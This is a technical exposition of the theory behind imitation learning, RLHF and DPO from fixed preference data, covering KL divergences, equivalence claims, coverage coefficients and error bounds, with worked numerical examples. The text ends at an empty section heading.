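# Data Coverage and Model-Class Assumptions in Guarantees for Imitation Learning from Preference Data

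## Imitation from a fixed set of comparisons, and what a guarantee promises

Developers of language models often finish a model's training with preference data, records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. Much of this training uses a fixed set of records, with no new judgements collected while the model learns, so the model has to extrapolate where the records are sparse. Theory, much of it borrowed from reinforcement learning, gives conditions under which such training recovers the best policy. These conditions are demanding, typically requiring that the records cover every relevant response, that the model can represent any behaviour, and that data and computation are unlimited.

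### Three responses and a hundred comparisons

Suppose the prompt "Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue" has only three possible responses. Response A is correct and clear, B is correct but clumsy, and C is a rhyming couplet. Before training, the model gives A and B equally often and never gives C. Raters have compared A with B 100 times and preferred A 75 times.

| Response | Probability before training (π_ref) | Comparisons won | Share of chosen responses (π_chosen) |
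|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.5 | 25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | never shown | 0 |

A language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. It generates a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The probability of a whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole response as one action. This loses little, because each token changes the state only by being added to the text.

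Training starts from a policy called the reference model, π_ref. The hundred records form the preference dataset, and each contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The chosen responses come from the chosen-response distribution, π_chosen.

To get from records of wins to something worth maximising, the theory needs a model of the raters. Nearly all of it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden reward r and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

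P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ are the two responses. If y₁'s reward exceeds y₂'s by log 3, about 1.1, then y₁ wins with probability 0.75. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

The model also rules out cycles, which pooled human judgements can contain. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three raters, each of whom has a consistent ranking of three answers. No reward function reproduces their pooled preferences, in which the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3.

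The last piece of equipment is a measure of how far one policy lies from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It has two directions. With π_chosen as the target and π as the policy in training:

Forward KL: KL(π_chosen‖π) = Σ_y π_chosen(y) · log[ π_chosen(y) / π(y) ]

Reverse KL: KL(π‖π_chosen) = Σ_y π(y) · log[ π(y) / π_chosen(y) ]

The two directions of KL can rank policies in opposite orders, because forward KL is sensitive to answers a policy leaves out and reverse KL to answers it adds. A policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of log(4/3), about 0.29, but an infinite forward KL, because the target sometimes gives B and the policy never does. A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a forward KL of 0.22 but an infinite reverse KL, because it sometimes gives C and the target never does.

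They also need different samples, a point on which Song and colleagues build much of their argument. Forward KL is an average over the target, and stored responses are enough to estimate it. Reverse KL is an average over the policy itself, so someone has to draw fresh responses from the policy. (Usage varies a little: Zeng and colleagues at one point attach the word "forward" to KL(π‖π_0), where π is the policy to be optimised and π_0 a default.)

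### Learning without new responses or new labels

In offline learning the learner draws no new responses and receives no new labels. The oldest offline method is behaviour cloning: choose the policy that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. On the hundred chosen responses, that means maximising

75 · log π(A) + 25 · log π(B),

and the maximum lies at 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Behaviour cloning has reproduced π_chosen. This is no accident of the numbers, because maximising likelihood is the same as minimising forward KL from the distribution of the data, once one drops a term that does not depend on the policy. For language models the procedure goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning.

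This counts as imitation if π_chosen is treated as the expert, as *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does. Nobody in the example demonstrated anything, but the model wrote the responses and the raters picked among them, and together these steps define a distribution that a learner can copy as it would copy a human demonstrator. Practitioners were already doing this. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) includes supervised training on the preferred responses among the standard methods it compares. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same step to build a reference model when none is available.

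An expert in this sense need not be good. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state that their expert is an arbitrary policy that need not be optimal. In the example, the expert gives the clumsy answer a quarter of the time, so a perfect imitator does too. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a misconception that half of people hold. One may want a model to know about the misconception without wanting it to assert it half the time.

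The two other methods that dominate practice are designed to do better than copying. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons by Bradley–Terry likelihood. It then samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to raise the average score, minus a penalty β · KL(π‖π_ref) for moving away from the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the stored comparisons with a supervised loss in which β · log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward, so it needs no separate reward model or sampling.

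DPO is therefore fully offline. RLHF is only partly offline, because it draws new responses but collects no new human labels. Every score comes from a reward model trained only on the old comparisons. For this reason, Tajwar and colleagues class RLHF with offline model-based reinforcement learning.

Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF is itself imitation of π_chosen. In the example, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective with β = 1 gives A and B probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which match π_chosen exactly. With β = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which do not match. Even the match at β = 1 depends on there being only two responses. If raters saw three responses equally often in pairs of distinct responses, the best one could never make up more than two thirds of the winners, however much better it was, while the RLHF optimum could put nearly all its probability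 on it. Treating RLHF as imitation is a useful way to understand the reward-fitting step, but the RLHF optimum and the distribution of the winners are generally different targets, so a guarantee of reaching one does not extend to the other.

### The form of a guarantee

Write J(π) for the value of a policy: its average true reward, in some papers minus the KL penalty. A typical theorem then has this form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset,

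J(π_comp) − J(π̂) ≤ gap,

where π̂ is the policy that training returns and π_comp is a comparison policy that the theorem names. The probability is there because any dataset can be unlucky.

Classical behaviour cloning provides a clean instance. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class Π of policies, the expert belongs to Π (the assumption of realizability) and the expert never randomises. Then, as Foster and colleagues set out, the textbook gap is of order

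R · H · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

with n recorded trajectories of H steps each and a total reward between 0 and R. Put in a million policies, δ = 0.05, ten thousand trajectories, R = 1 and H = 100, and the gap comes to about 0.17, up to a constant that the notation hides. Doubling the data halves it. Squaring the number of policies only about doubles it, which is why large classes are affordable in this kind of theory.

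The factor H reflects compounding errors, where a small early mistake takes the learner into text unlike anything in its training data and it makes further mistakes there. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the same problem in language models that continue their own output. Researchers long preferred online imitation for this reason, since the expert tells the learner at each step what it would have done instead. Foster and colleagues show that much of the penalty came from the choice of loss function. If the learner minimises the logarithmic loss (that is, maximises likelihood) and uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, the factor H disappears and 0.17 becomes roughly 0.002. In their 2024 experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the drop in performance likewise did not grow with the length of the task. The pattern was less clear in small language-generation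 tests.

Experts that randomise, such as π_chosen, are harder to imitate. Their bound depends on a variance term, and Foster and colleagues prove that when the total reward can grow with the number of steps, a quadratic dependence on that number is in general unavoidable.

This theorem contains no condition about coverage. The expert produced the data, so the data are plentiful exactly where the comparison policy goes. The picture changes as soon as one asks to compete with the optimal policy instead. For DPO, Song and colleagues prove a gap of order

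C · √ε,

where ε is the average squared error of the policy's implicit reward on responses from the reference model, and C is a coverage coefficient: the largest ratio between the probability that any policy gives a response and the probability that the reference model gives it. An ε of 0.0001 looks excellent. With C = 1,000 it still allows a gap of order 10, which is useless when the rewards of A and B differ by 1.1.

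### Four sources of error

A gap of this kind can have four causes, and the example can show each of them separately.

The policy class may not contain the target, π_chosen. Suppose a network represents A and B so similarly that it must give them equal probability. If B's reward is set to zero, the network's average reward is at most 0.55, while π_chosen would earn 0.82. This gap is approximation error, and more comparisons would not reduce it. Raters who violate the Bradley–Terry model cause a similar failure one step earlier, in the reward class, because no reward function in that class fits their preferences.

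Estimation error arises because the data are finite. If A's true chance of winning is 0.75, a hundred comparisons could easily give 70 or 80 wins, and the learner would match the observed rate rather than the true one.

There can also be coverage error, which arises when the learned policy, or the policy it is compared with, produces responses that the data barely cover. In the example, the couplet C is an extreme case because the stored set contains no evidence of whether raters would have liked it.

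Finally, the optimiser may stop before it minimises the loss. Training that starts at 0.5 and halts at 0.6 could still have increased the likelihood, even though the class, the data and the coverage were all adequate. The theorems commonly exclude this computation error by studying the exact minimiser of the loss. Zeng and colleagues object that exact minimisation is not possible for non-convex policy classes such as neural networks, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects a cloned policy's performance.

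The split between approximation and estimation error is standard in learning theory. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) adds a term for the mismatch between the distribution a policy learned on and the one it faces. One of its corollaries uses the ordinary notion of approximation error, but the resulting bound depends on the worst-case mismatch. It is therefore a little misleading to treat approximation, estimation, computation and coverage as four amounts that simply add up. In the DPO bound too, the first three all contribute to ε, and coverage multiplies the result, so poor coverage magnifies every other error.

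### What "infinite" can mean

Claims that different methods share an optimum usually assume that something is infinite, but what is infinite can differ from one claim to another.

A guarantee can assume unlimited data. The training loss then becomes the population loss, its average over the true data distribution, and estimation error vanishes, but only on average over that distribution. Song and colleagues stress that the supposed equivalence of DPO and RLHF needs the implicit reward to be right for every response, and that a supervised learner can at best be accurate on the kind of data it was trained on.

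It can also mean an unrestricted model class. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, prove that their training objective leads to the ideal policy "given unlimited model capacity". They also note that minimising forward KL and minimising reverse KL have the same solution in theory, but may produce different policies when the model class is too limited to contain that solution. Unlimited capacity removes approximation error but not the error that comes from a small dataset.

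It can also mean unlimited computation, which removes the error of an optimiser that stops early. This is what the wording in Tajwar and colleagues literally means. They write that RLHF, DPO and supervised methods all aim at identical optimal policies, but reaching them would take full data coverage and infinite computation. Xiao and colleagues repeat the condition almost word for word when they ask why supervised fine-tuning does worse than RLHF if both should reach the same policy.

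Taken literally, that condition is incomplete, because the claim also requires a rich enough model class and enough data. A learner with full coverage and unlimited computing time still ends at 0.5 and 0.5 if its network cannot distinguish A from B. The phrase may imply both requirements (unlimited computation could train an unlimitedly large model, and "full coverage" could mean unlimited data), but they are separate assumptions and fail for different reasons.

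Coverage has to come from something other than more comparisons of the same two responses, a richer policy class or a better optimiser. Even with infinitely many comparisons of A with B, a tabular class (one free parameter for every response, so that any policy is available) and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum, DPO with β = 1 fixes only the ratio of π(A) to π(B), at three to one. If we write a policy as its probabilities for A, B and the response nobody compared, then (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) all attain the minimum. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a more extreme version in which A always wins. In that version, the loss is just as low for policies that split their probability between A and the uncompared response in almost any proportion.

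Under the same conditions, behaviour cloning gives C a probability of exactly zero, only because C never appeared among the winners. More comparisons of A with B do not change either result. Determining what a policy should do with C requires either a comparison that includes C or an assumption that relates its reward to the rewards of A and B.

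## What the ideal theorems say, and where each assumption enters

The claim that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy is based on about a page of algebra by Rafailov and colleagues, which describes the best possible policy. Whether a trained model reaches that policy depends on further assumptions, which enter at different steps.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises the average reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model:

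Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

(The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas here leave out x.) To find the maximum, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,  where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Written in terms of π*, the RLHF objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

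Z does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL term. That term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

In the sky example, let B's reward be 0, A's reward log 3 and β = 1. The reference model gives A and B 0.5 each, and the multipliers are 3 and 1, so the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. They sum to Z = 2, so π* gives A and B probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The average reward is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.13. The difference is 0.69, which matches the formula's value of log 2.

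This is the step that needs a tabular class. Rafailov and colleagues carry it out for a "general non-parametric policy class". A smaller class would also work if it contained π*, but this is hard to check in advance because π* depends on the unknown reward. If the class lacks π*, its best policy is the one that minimizes KL(π‖π*), and that policy need not satisfy the formula for π*.

The next step is to solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

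r(y) = β · log[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β · log Z.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The equation holds for π*, but in general it fails for the best policy in a restricted class. In the earlier example, the best policy for the network that must give A and B equal probability gives each 0.5, so its implicit reward is zero for both, although the true rewards differ by 1.1. *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues more generally that training inevitably constrains what the model can learn, which invalidates the change of variables behind DPO. The paper instead derives DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem, which remains valid under such constraints.

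Inverting the formula also requires π_ref to give every response a positive probability, which Rafailov and colleagues assume in their proof. The assumption fails for the couplet C in the sky example, where π_ref(C) = 0. The optimal policy then gives C zero probability whatever its reward, and the ratio inside the logarithm is 0/0. Language models usually satisfy the assumption because their output layer gives every token some positive probability, however small. Under this assumption, Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, corresponds to exactly one policy, so searching over all policies is as good as searching over all rewards.

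One obstacle remains, which is Z. It is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, only the difference between two rewards matters, and β · log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β · log[ π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ] − β · log[ π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ] ).

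In the example this is σ(log 1.5 − log 0.5) = σ(log 3) = 0.75, as it should be. (Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses.)

To get a training loss, put the policy in training where π* stands and measure how well it predicts the recorded choices. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

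L(π) = −E[ log σ( β · log[ π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ] − β · log[ π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ] ) ],

where E is the average over the records.

### From a low loss back to the best policy

The derivation starts from π* and shows how it predicts comparisons. Training instead uses comparisons to find a policy that predicts them well, and a guarantee requires this policy to be π*.

Take one pair of responses, and suppose the first truly wins with probability p while the policy predicts q. The pair contributes

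−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

to the loss, and this is smallest at q = p. This is the step that needs the population loss. Only then are the weights p and 1 − p the true ones, so that the minimiser gets the reward difference right for every pair that raters compare. With a hundred records, the weights are the observed shares, and the policy inherits any luck in them.

The problem is worse with very few records. If the only record is a single win for A over B, A's observed share of wins is 1, which no finite reward difference can match. The loss therefore keeps falling as the policy's odds of A over B grow, and never reaches a minimum. In a tabular class, the same happens with any pair that raters judged only once, if neither response appears in another comparison.

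The remaining requirement is coverage, which is slightly stronger than having every response appear in the data. Suppose a prompt has four responses, and raters compare the first only with the second and the third only with the fourth. The loss fixes the ratio of probabilities within each pair, but not how much probability each pair gets in total. It determines the whole policy only if a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) states this as a condition on the graph of comparisons for each prompt, which its argument requires to extend results about pairs to whole policies.

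The condition holds automatically if developers sample both responses independently from a reference model that gives every response positive probability, because every pair then occurs in the population. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard DPO procedure this way, but they add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. If the pairs come from some other model, the algebra still works, but coverage is no longer automatic.

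The same requirements apply to RLHF. Its reward model is trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss as DPO, so it needs the same data to recover the true reward differences. RLHF also needs its reinforcement learning step to find the exact maximum of its objective.

### Does RLHF imitate the winners?

The formula for π* turns any reward into a policy, so a reward model in effect learns a policy. Xiao and colleagues argue that this policy is π_chosen.

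They start with the policy that a reward r produces when β = 1, which is π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z, and fit r by behaviour cloning, so that π_r imitates the chosen responses. Minimising KL(π_chosen‖π_r) amounts to minimising the average over the records of

−r(y_w) + log Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)).

The sum is again the intractable Z. Xiao and colleagues replace the reference distribution in it with one that puts a weight of ½ on each of the two responses in the record. Apart from a constant, the expression becomes

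−r(y_w) + log[ exp(r(y_w)) + exp(r(y_l)) ] = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ),

which is the Bradley–Terry loss of an ordinary reward model. So, they conclude, reward learning is behaviour cloning of the chosen responses.

The reward defines a policy π*, but sampling from it directly would take a lot of computation because of Z. The reinforcement learning step then distils π* into a network that can generate text in the usual way, by minimising the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*). This part of the argument is exact, since maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising this divergence.

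Xiao and colleagues state that for β = 1 the winners' distribution, the policy induced by the reward and the final policy coincide at equilibrium. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses should then reach the same policy, though they say this requires "full data coverage and infinite computations". They attribute the gap seen in practice to the different directions of KL divergence.

Replacing the reference distribution is the weak point, and three responses are enough to test it. In the following calculation, which is not from any of these papers, the reference model is uniform, the exponentiated rewards are 1, 2 and 4, β = 1, and raters compare all three distinct pairs equally often.

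| | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated reward | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chosen responses (π_chosen) | 0.178 | 0.333 | 0.489 |
| RLHF and DPO optimum | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |

The best response beats the worst with probability 4/5 and the middle one with probability 4/6. Each pair makes up a third of the data, so the best response's share of the winners is (0.8 + 0.667)/3, or 0.489. Its probability under the RLHF optimum is 4/(1 + 2 + 4), or 0.571.

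Every ideal condition holds here, including unlimited data, complete coverage, a tabular class and exact optimisation, yet supervised fine-tuning converges to the third row and RLHF to the fourth. No choice of β makes the two distributions match. In the RLHF optimum, the ratio of the best response's probability to the middle one's always equals the ratio of the middle one's to the worst one's, while among the winners these ratios are 1.47 and 1.88.

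In this example, π_chosen falls short of the optimum by only about 0.014 on the RLHF objective. The shortfall grows when one response is so much better than the others that its share of the winners nears the two-thirds ceiling. With exponentiated rewards of 1, 1 and 100, it is 0.71.

If raters compare two independent draws from the reference model, a response's share of the winners is at most twice its reference probability, because it has two chances to be drawn and at best wins every comparison it enters. A response that the reference model produces once in a thousand draws can therefore make up at most 0.2% of the winners, however good it is. RLHF could bring that response's probability close to 1 if its reward were high enough.

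The replacement changes the result because the original cloning loss compares the winner with every response the reference model might give, while the Bradley–Terry loss compares it only with the response it was paired with. Reward learning is more accurately described as cloning the rater's choice within a pair. That choice depends only on the two rewards, whereas the overall distribution of winners also depends on which responses were paired. If half of the comparisons in the example had been between the worst and middle responses, and a quarter between each of the other two pairs, the best response's share of the winners would have dropped to 0.367, but the RLHF optimum would have stayed the same.

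The equality holds if raters see all three responses at once and choose each with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, as in the Plackett–Luce model. The shares are then 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which equal the RLHF optimum. When the reference model gives only two responses, as in the sky example, an ordinary comparison shows both, so the equality holds under the same choice rule.

So the statement about full coverage and infinite computation is wrong, outside special cases, for supervised fine-tuning on the winners of pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data and a tabular class. The same applies to direct imitation learning (DIL), the method Xiao and colleagues propose, at least as they state its objective. DIL drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and minimises KL(π‖π_chosen), so its target is the distribution of the winners. They report that DIL outperforms existing methods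 on several benchmarks, but this can't be because it reaches the RLHF optimum more reliably.

### When two stages give the same policy as one

An unlucky set of comparisons would mislead RLHF and DPO in the same way, so guaranteeing that they agree is easier than guaranteeing that either is right. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that they agree for datasets of any size.

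The main condition relates two model classes, the set Π of policies that training can reach and the set R of rewards that the reward model can represent. R must consist of exactly the functions log π(y) for policies π in Π.

The first theorem uses an entropy bonus in place of the reference model, which is equivalent to penalising the policy for leaving the uniform distribution. In the proof, the reward model and the direct method minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so if the direct method finds a policy π̂, the fitted reward is log π̂. The policy that maximises this reward plus entropy is proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂ itself. Since π̂ belongs to Π, the reinforcement learning step can reach it and so returns the same policy as the direct method.

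This proof does not require π̂ to fit the preferences well. Suppose Π contains only two policies, which give A and B probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), and A wins 75% of comparisons. The direct method picks the second policy because its prediction of 60% wins for A is the closer of the two. Reward modeling picks the matching reward, and reinforcement learning on that reward returns the same policy, so both methods predict 60% instead of 75%.

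Swamy and colleagues also make the argument informally. A reward model can only lose information contained in the comparisons, and sampling new responses from the policy cannot add information because those responses come with no new human labels.

Restoring the reference model to the loss requires a realizability assumption. The second theorem concludes that RLHF and DPO coincide if the condition on R holds and the class Π contains the policies that minimise the loss over all policies, both with and without the reference model in the loss. This assumption is needed because DPO's implicit reward is log π − log π_ref, while the reward model's functions have the form log π, and in a small class these can be different sets of functions.

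A small example, again not from the paper, shows the difference. The two policies are the same as before, the reference model is (0.6, 0.4), β = 1, and A wins only 40% of comparisons. The reward model can represent only a tie or an advantage for A, so its best fit is a tie, and RLHF stays at the reference model. DPO moves to (0.5, 0.5), because lowering A's probability from 0.6 to 0.5 corresponds to a predicted win rate of exactly 40%. This is the true optimum, which RLHF misses because the policy that minimises the loss without a reference model, (0.4, 0.6), lies outside Π.

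Swamy and colleagues say that the agreement also holds regardless of coverage, but their proofs assume for simplicity that each minimiser is unique. They note that one can otherwise apply the argument to sets of minimisers. With an uncompared response there are many minimisers, so even if RLHF and DPO have the same set, two training runs may reach different ones. The sets themselves differ if the reference model never gives the uncompared response. In the sky example, DPO's minimisers include (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but RLHF can't return this policy because giving C any probability makes the KL penalty infinite.

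The condition on the classes is also stronger than it looks. Developers often build a reward model by replacing the last layer of the policy's network with one that outputs a single score. The two networks are then nearly identical, but the functions each learns easily may be very different. For example, a reward model only has to check two line endings to score a couplet for rhyme, but a policy has to account for possible second endings when it chooses the first, because the right probability for each token depends on all the ways the text could continue.

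Swamy and colleagues use this difference to explain the advantage of RLHF-style training. They prove, again assuming realizability, that if the reward model effectively searches a smaller set of simple rewards, RLHF amounts to maximum likelihood over only those policies that are optimal for some reward in that set. If the set contains a good reward, the smaller search should need fewer comparisons. RLHF-style training did better in most of their experiments, and they expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited data. On this account, the methods are still equivalent in the ideal case but differ in how much data they need to approach it.

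### A reference model that disagrees with the raters

In a stronger objection, Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives every human-preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. RLHF doesn't guarantee this, because the KL penalty can keep the policy close to a reference model that gives the rejected response the higher probability.

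For example, let A's reward exceed B's by log 3 and set β = 1, as before, but let the reference model give A a probability of only 0.1 and B 0.9. The reward multiplies the odds of A against B by three, from 1:9 to 1:3. Raters prefer A three times out of four, and the RLHF optimum gives B three times out of four. According to the theorem, DPO should now end up somewhere else. One can check this by computing the population loss for a few policies, with A winning 75% of comparisons:

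| Policy's probability of A | Predicted win rate of A | Population DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 (RLHF optimum) | 0.75 | 0.562 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.655 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.860 |

The loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum, even though that policy prefers the response that raters like less. Policies that favour A more strongly have a higher loss because they predict too few wins for B. In the DPO gradient, each record pushes the policy towards its winner, with a weight equal to the probability that the policy assigned to the opposite outcome. At the optimum, the total weight is 0.75 × 0.25 for A's wins and 0.25 × 0.75 for B's, so they cancel.

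The mistake is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start at the RLHF optimum, shift some probability towards the preferred response, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the records in which the preferred response won. Under the Bradley–Terry model the other response sometimes wins too, and the loss on those records rises. For a very small shift the two effects cancel, and for any larger shift the total loss rises. The other half of their proof relies on different data, using noisy Bradley–Terry labels to show that the RLHF optimum minimises the DPO loss.

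If the labels are instead deterministic, A wins every recorded comparison. Counting only A's wins is then correct, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of A approaches 1. DPO moves away from the RLHF optimum for the true reward, but it would also do so if the reference model had favoured A from the start. The same can happen in a finite dataset with one label per pair.

The ranking condition therefore doesn't determine whether DPO and RLHF agree. With the population loss, noisy Bradley–Terry labels and the other ideal conditions, they agree whichever response is more likely under the reference model. With one-sided labels, DPO departs from the optimum for the true reward in either case. The reward gap in a tabular reward model fitted to the same labels also grows without limit, so RLHF as developers run it would drift in the same direction. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix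 that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response is more likely under the RLHF optimum. They then place DPO's optimum at an infinite log-ratio between the two responses, which is true only for one-sided labels.

Their work does show that the shared target may not be what people want. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for policies that improve on the reference model but still favour the rejected response, and the RLHF optimum in the example above is one of these policies. Someone who wants the policy to favour the preferred response should object to the KL penalty or the reference model, rather than to DPO's derivation.

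It is harder to say how often this matters. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues find that the ranking condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset. The reward term that should correct the reference model's ranking averages only 0.20, while the log-ratio between the reference probabilities of the two responses has a standard deviation of 46.69. Such a large spread is unsurprising, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and longer responses tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality. A model can usually give good long answers even if each one is far less likely than a particular short answer, because it can word long answers in many ways.

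Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the policy must favour the chosen response more strongly. They tested CPO against DPO by starting both from reference models deliberately trained on rejected responses. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a baseline, CPO achieved length-adjusted win rates of 24% to 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. This suggests that it helps to move further from a bad reference model, which a smaller β would also allow. The result doesn't support the equivalence theorem, because CPO changes the objective and therefore the target policy.

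## How data coverage enters the error bound

In the DPO bound of order C√ε, the coverage coefficient C magnifies the error on the data. A policy can therefore fit the data almost perfectly and still do badly if it mostly generates responses that are rare in the data.

### Global, local and single-policy coverage

Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the process behind the data gives response y to prompt x. In most of the theorems below, μ is the reference model. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

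C(π) = max over x and y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x),

where x ranges over the prompts that can occur and 0/0 counts as 0. In the sky example, μ gives A and B half the time each and never gives the couplet. A policy that always answers A therefore has a coefficient of 2, the optimum with 0.75 and 0.25 has 1.5, and any policy that sometimes gives the couplet has an infinite one.

Theorems differ in how many policies need a small coefficient.

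| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Global coverage | C(π) ≤ C_glo for every policy π |
| Local coverage | C(π) ≤ C_loc for every policy π with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ k, averaged over prompts |
| Single-policy coverage | C(π*) ≤ C_one for the optimal policy π* |

Global coverage implies local coverage, because the policies within reverse KL k of the reference model are a subset of all policies. Local coverage implies single-policy coverage if π* is within that radius. If the true rewards lie between −R and R, a radius of 2R/β is large enough to include π*.

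Neither implication works in reverse. The sky example lacks global coverage because a policy can give the couplet. But it has local coverage, with a coefficient of at most 2, because any policy that gives the couplet has infinite reverse KL.

Local coverage can be much worse than single-policy coverage. If the reference model and the optimal policy each give some response once in a million draws, that response does not raise the single-policy coefficient. But some policy within a reverse KL of 1 of the reference model gives the response 9.5% of the time, so the local coefficient is at least 95,000. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so a policy can have an enormous ratio on a response it gives only occasionally while staying within the KL limit. Song and colleagues point out that the local coefficient is always finite but can be exponentially large, so they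 have to assume it is reasonably small.

### From expert data to uniform data

The ratio came to preference learning from offline reinforcement learning, where researchers call it concentrability. Song and colleagues credit the global condition to a 2008 paper by Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári on fitted value iteration, which estimates the long-run value of actions from samples. In tasks with many steps, a policy's actions affect which states it reaches, so the ratio compares how often the policy visits a state and takes an action there with how often that pair appears in the data.

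Global coverage is hard to achieve in such tasks. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reachable under some policy. Data spread uniformly over all the combinations would satisfy the condition, but the coefficient and the amount of data needed would grow with the number of positions.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the coefficient of an optimal policy, C*, to place datasets on a scale. At C* = 1, the data come from an optimal policy, and imitation is the natural method. Data towards the other end give every state-action pair at least some minimum probability, so C* is at most one divided by that minimum. Researchers had mostly studied these extremes separately and found different rates. With N samples, the gap to the comparison policy falls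 like 1/N for imitation of an expert and like 1/√N for offline reinforcement learning on uniform data.

For one-step problems with S ≥ 2 different states (or prompts) and numerical rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues give a single formula that connects the two rates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is

√( S(C* − 1)/N ) + S/N.

"Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning: A Tale of Pessimism" measures data coverage by C*, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. For contextual bandits with S states and N samples, it bounds the learned policy's expected shortfall in reward by √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, up to constants and log factors. With 10 states and 10,000 samples, this expression is 0.001 for C* = 1, 0.011 for C* = 1.1, 0.033 for C* = 2 and 0.32 for C* = 100.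 The paper also proves that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

The method reaches this rate by subtracting a penalty from each action's average reward, with a larger penalty for actions that occur less often in the data. This pessimism, or some similar precaution, is necessary. Suppose the best action always pays 0.5 and makes up more than 90% of the data, while each of many other actions pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Some of the rare actions will occur only once and happen to pay 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will choose one of these and lose 0.25 in expected reward. More data does not reliably prevent this, because for every dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a problem of this kind with a comparable loss.

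In this example, the data cover the optimal action very well but barely cover the action the learner picks. An error bound therefore has to account for coverage of the learned policy as well as the optimal one.

### The proof, line by line

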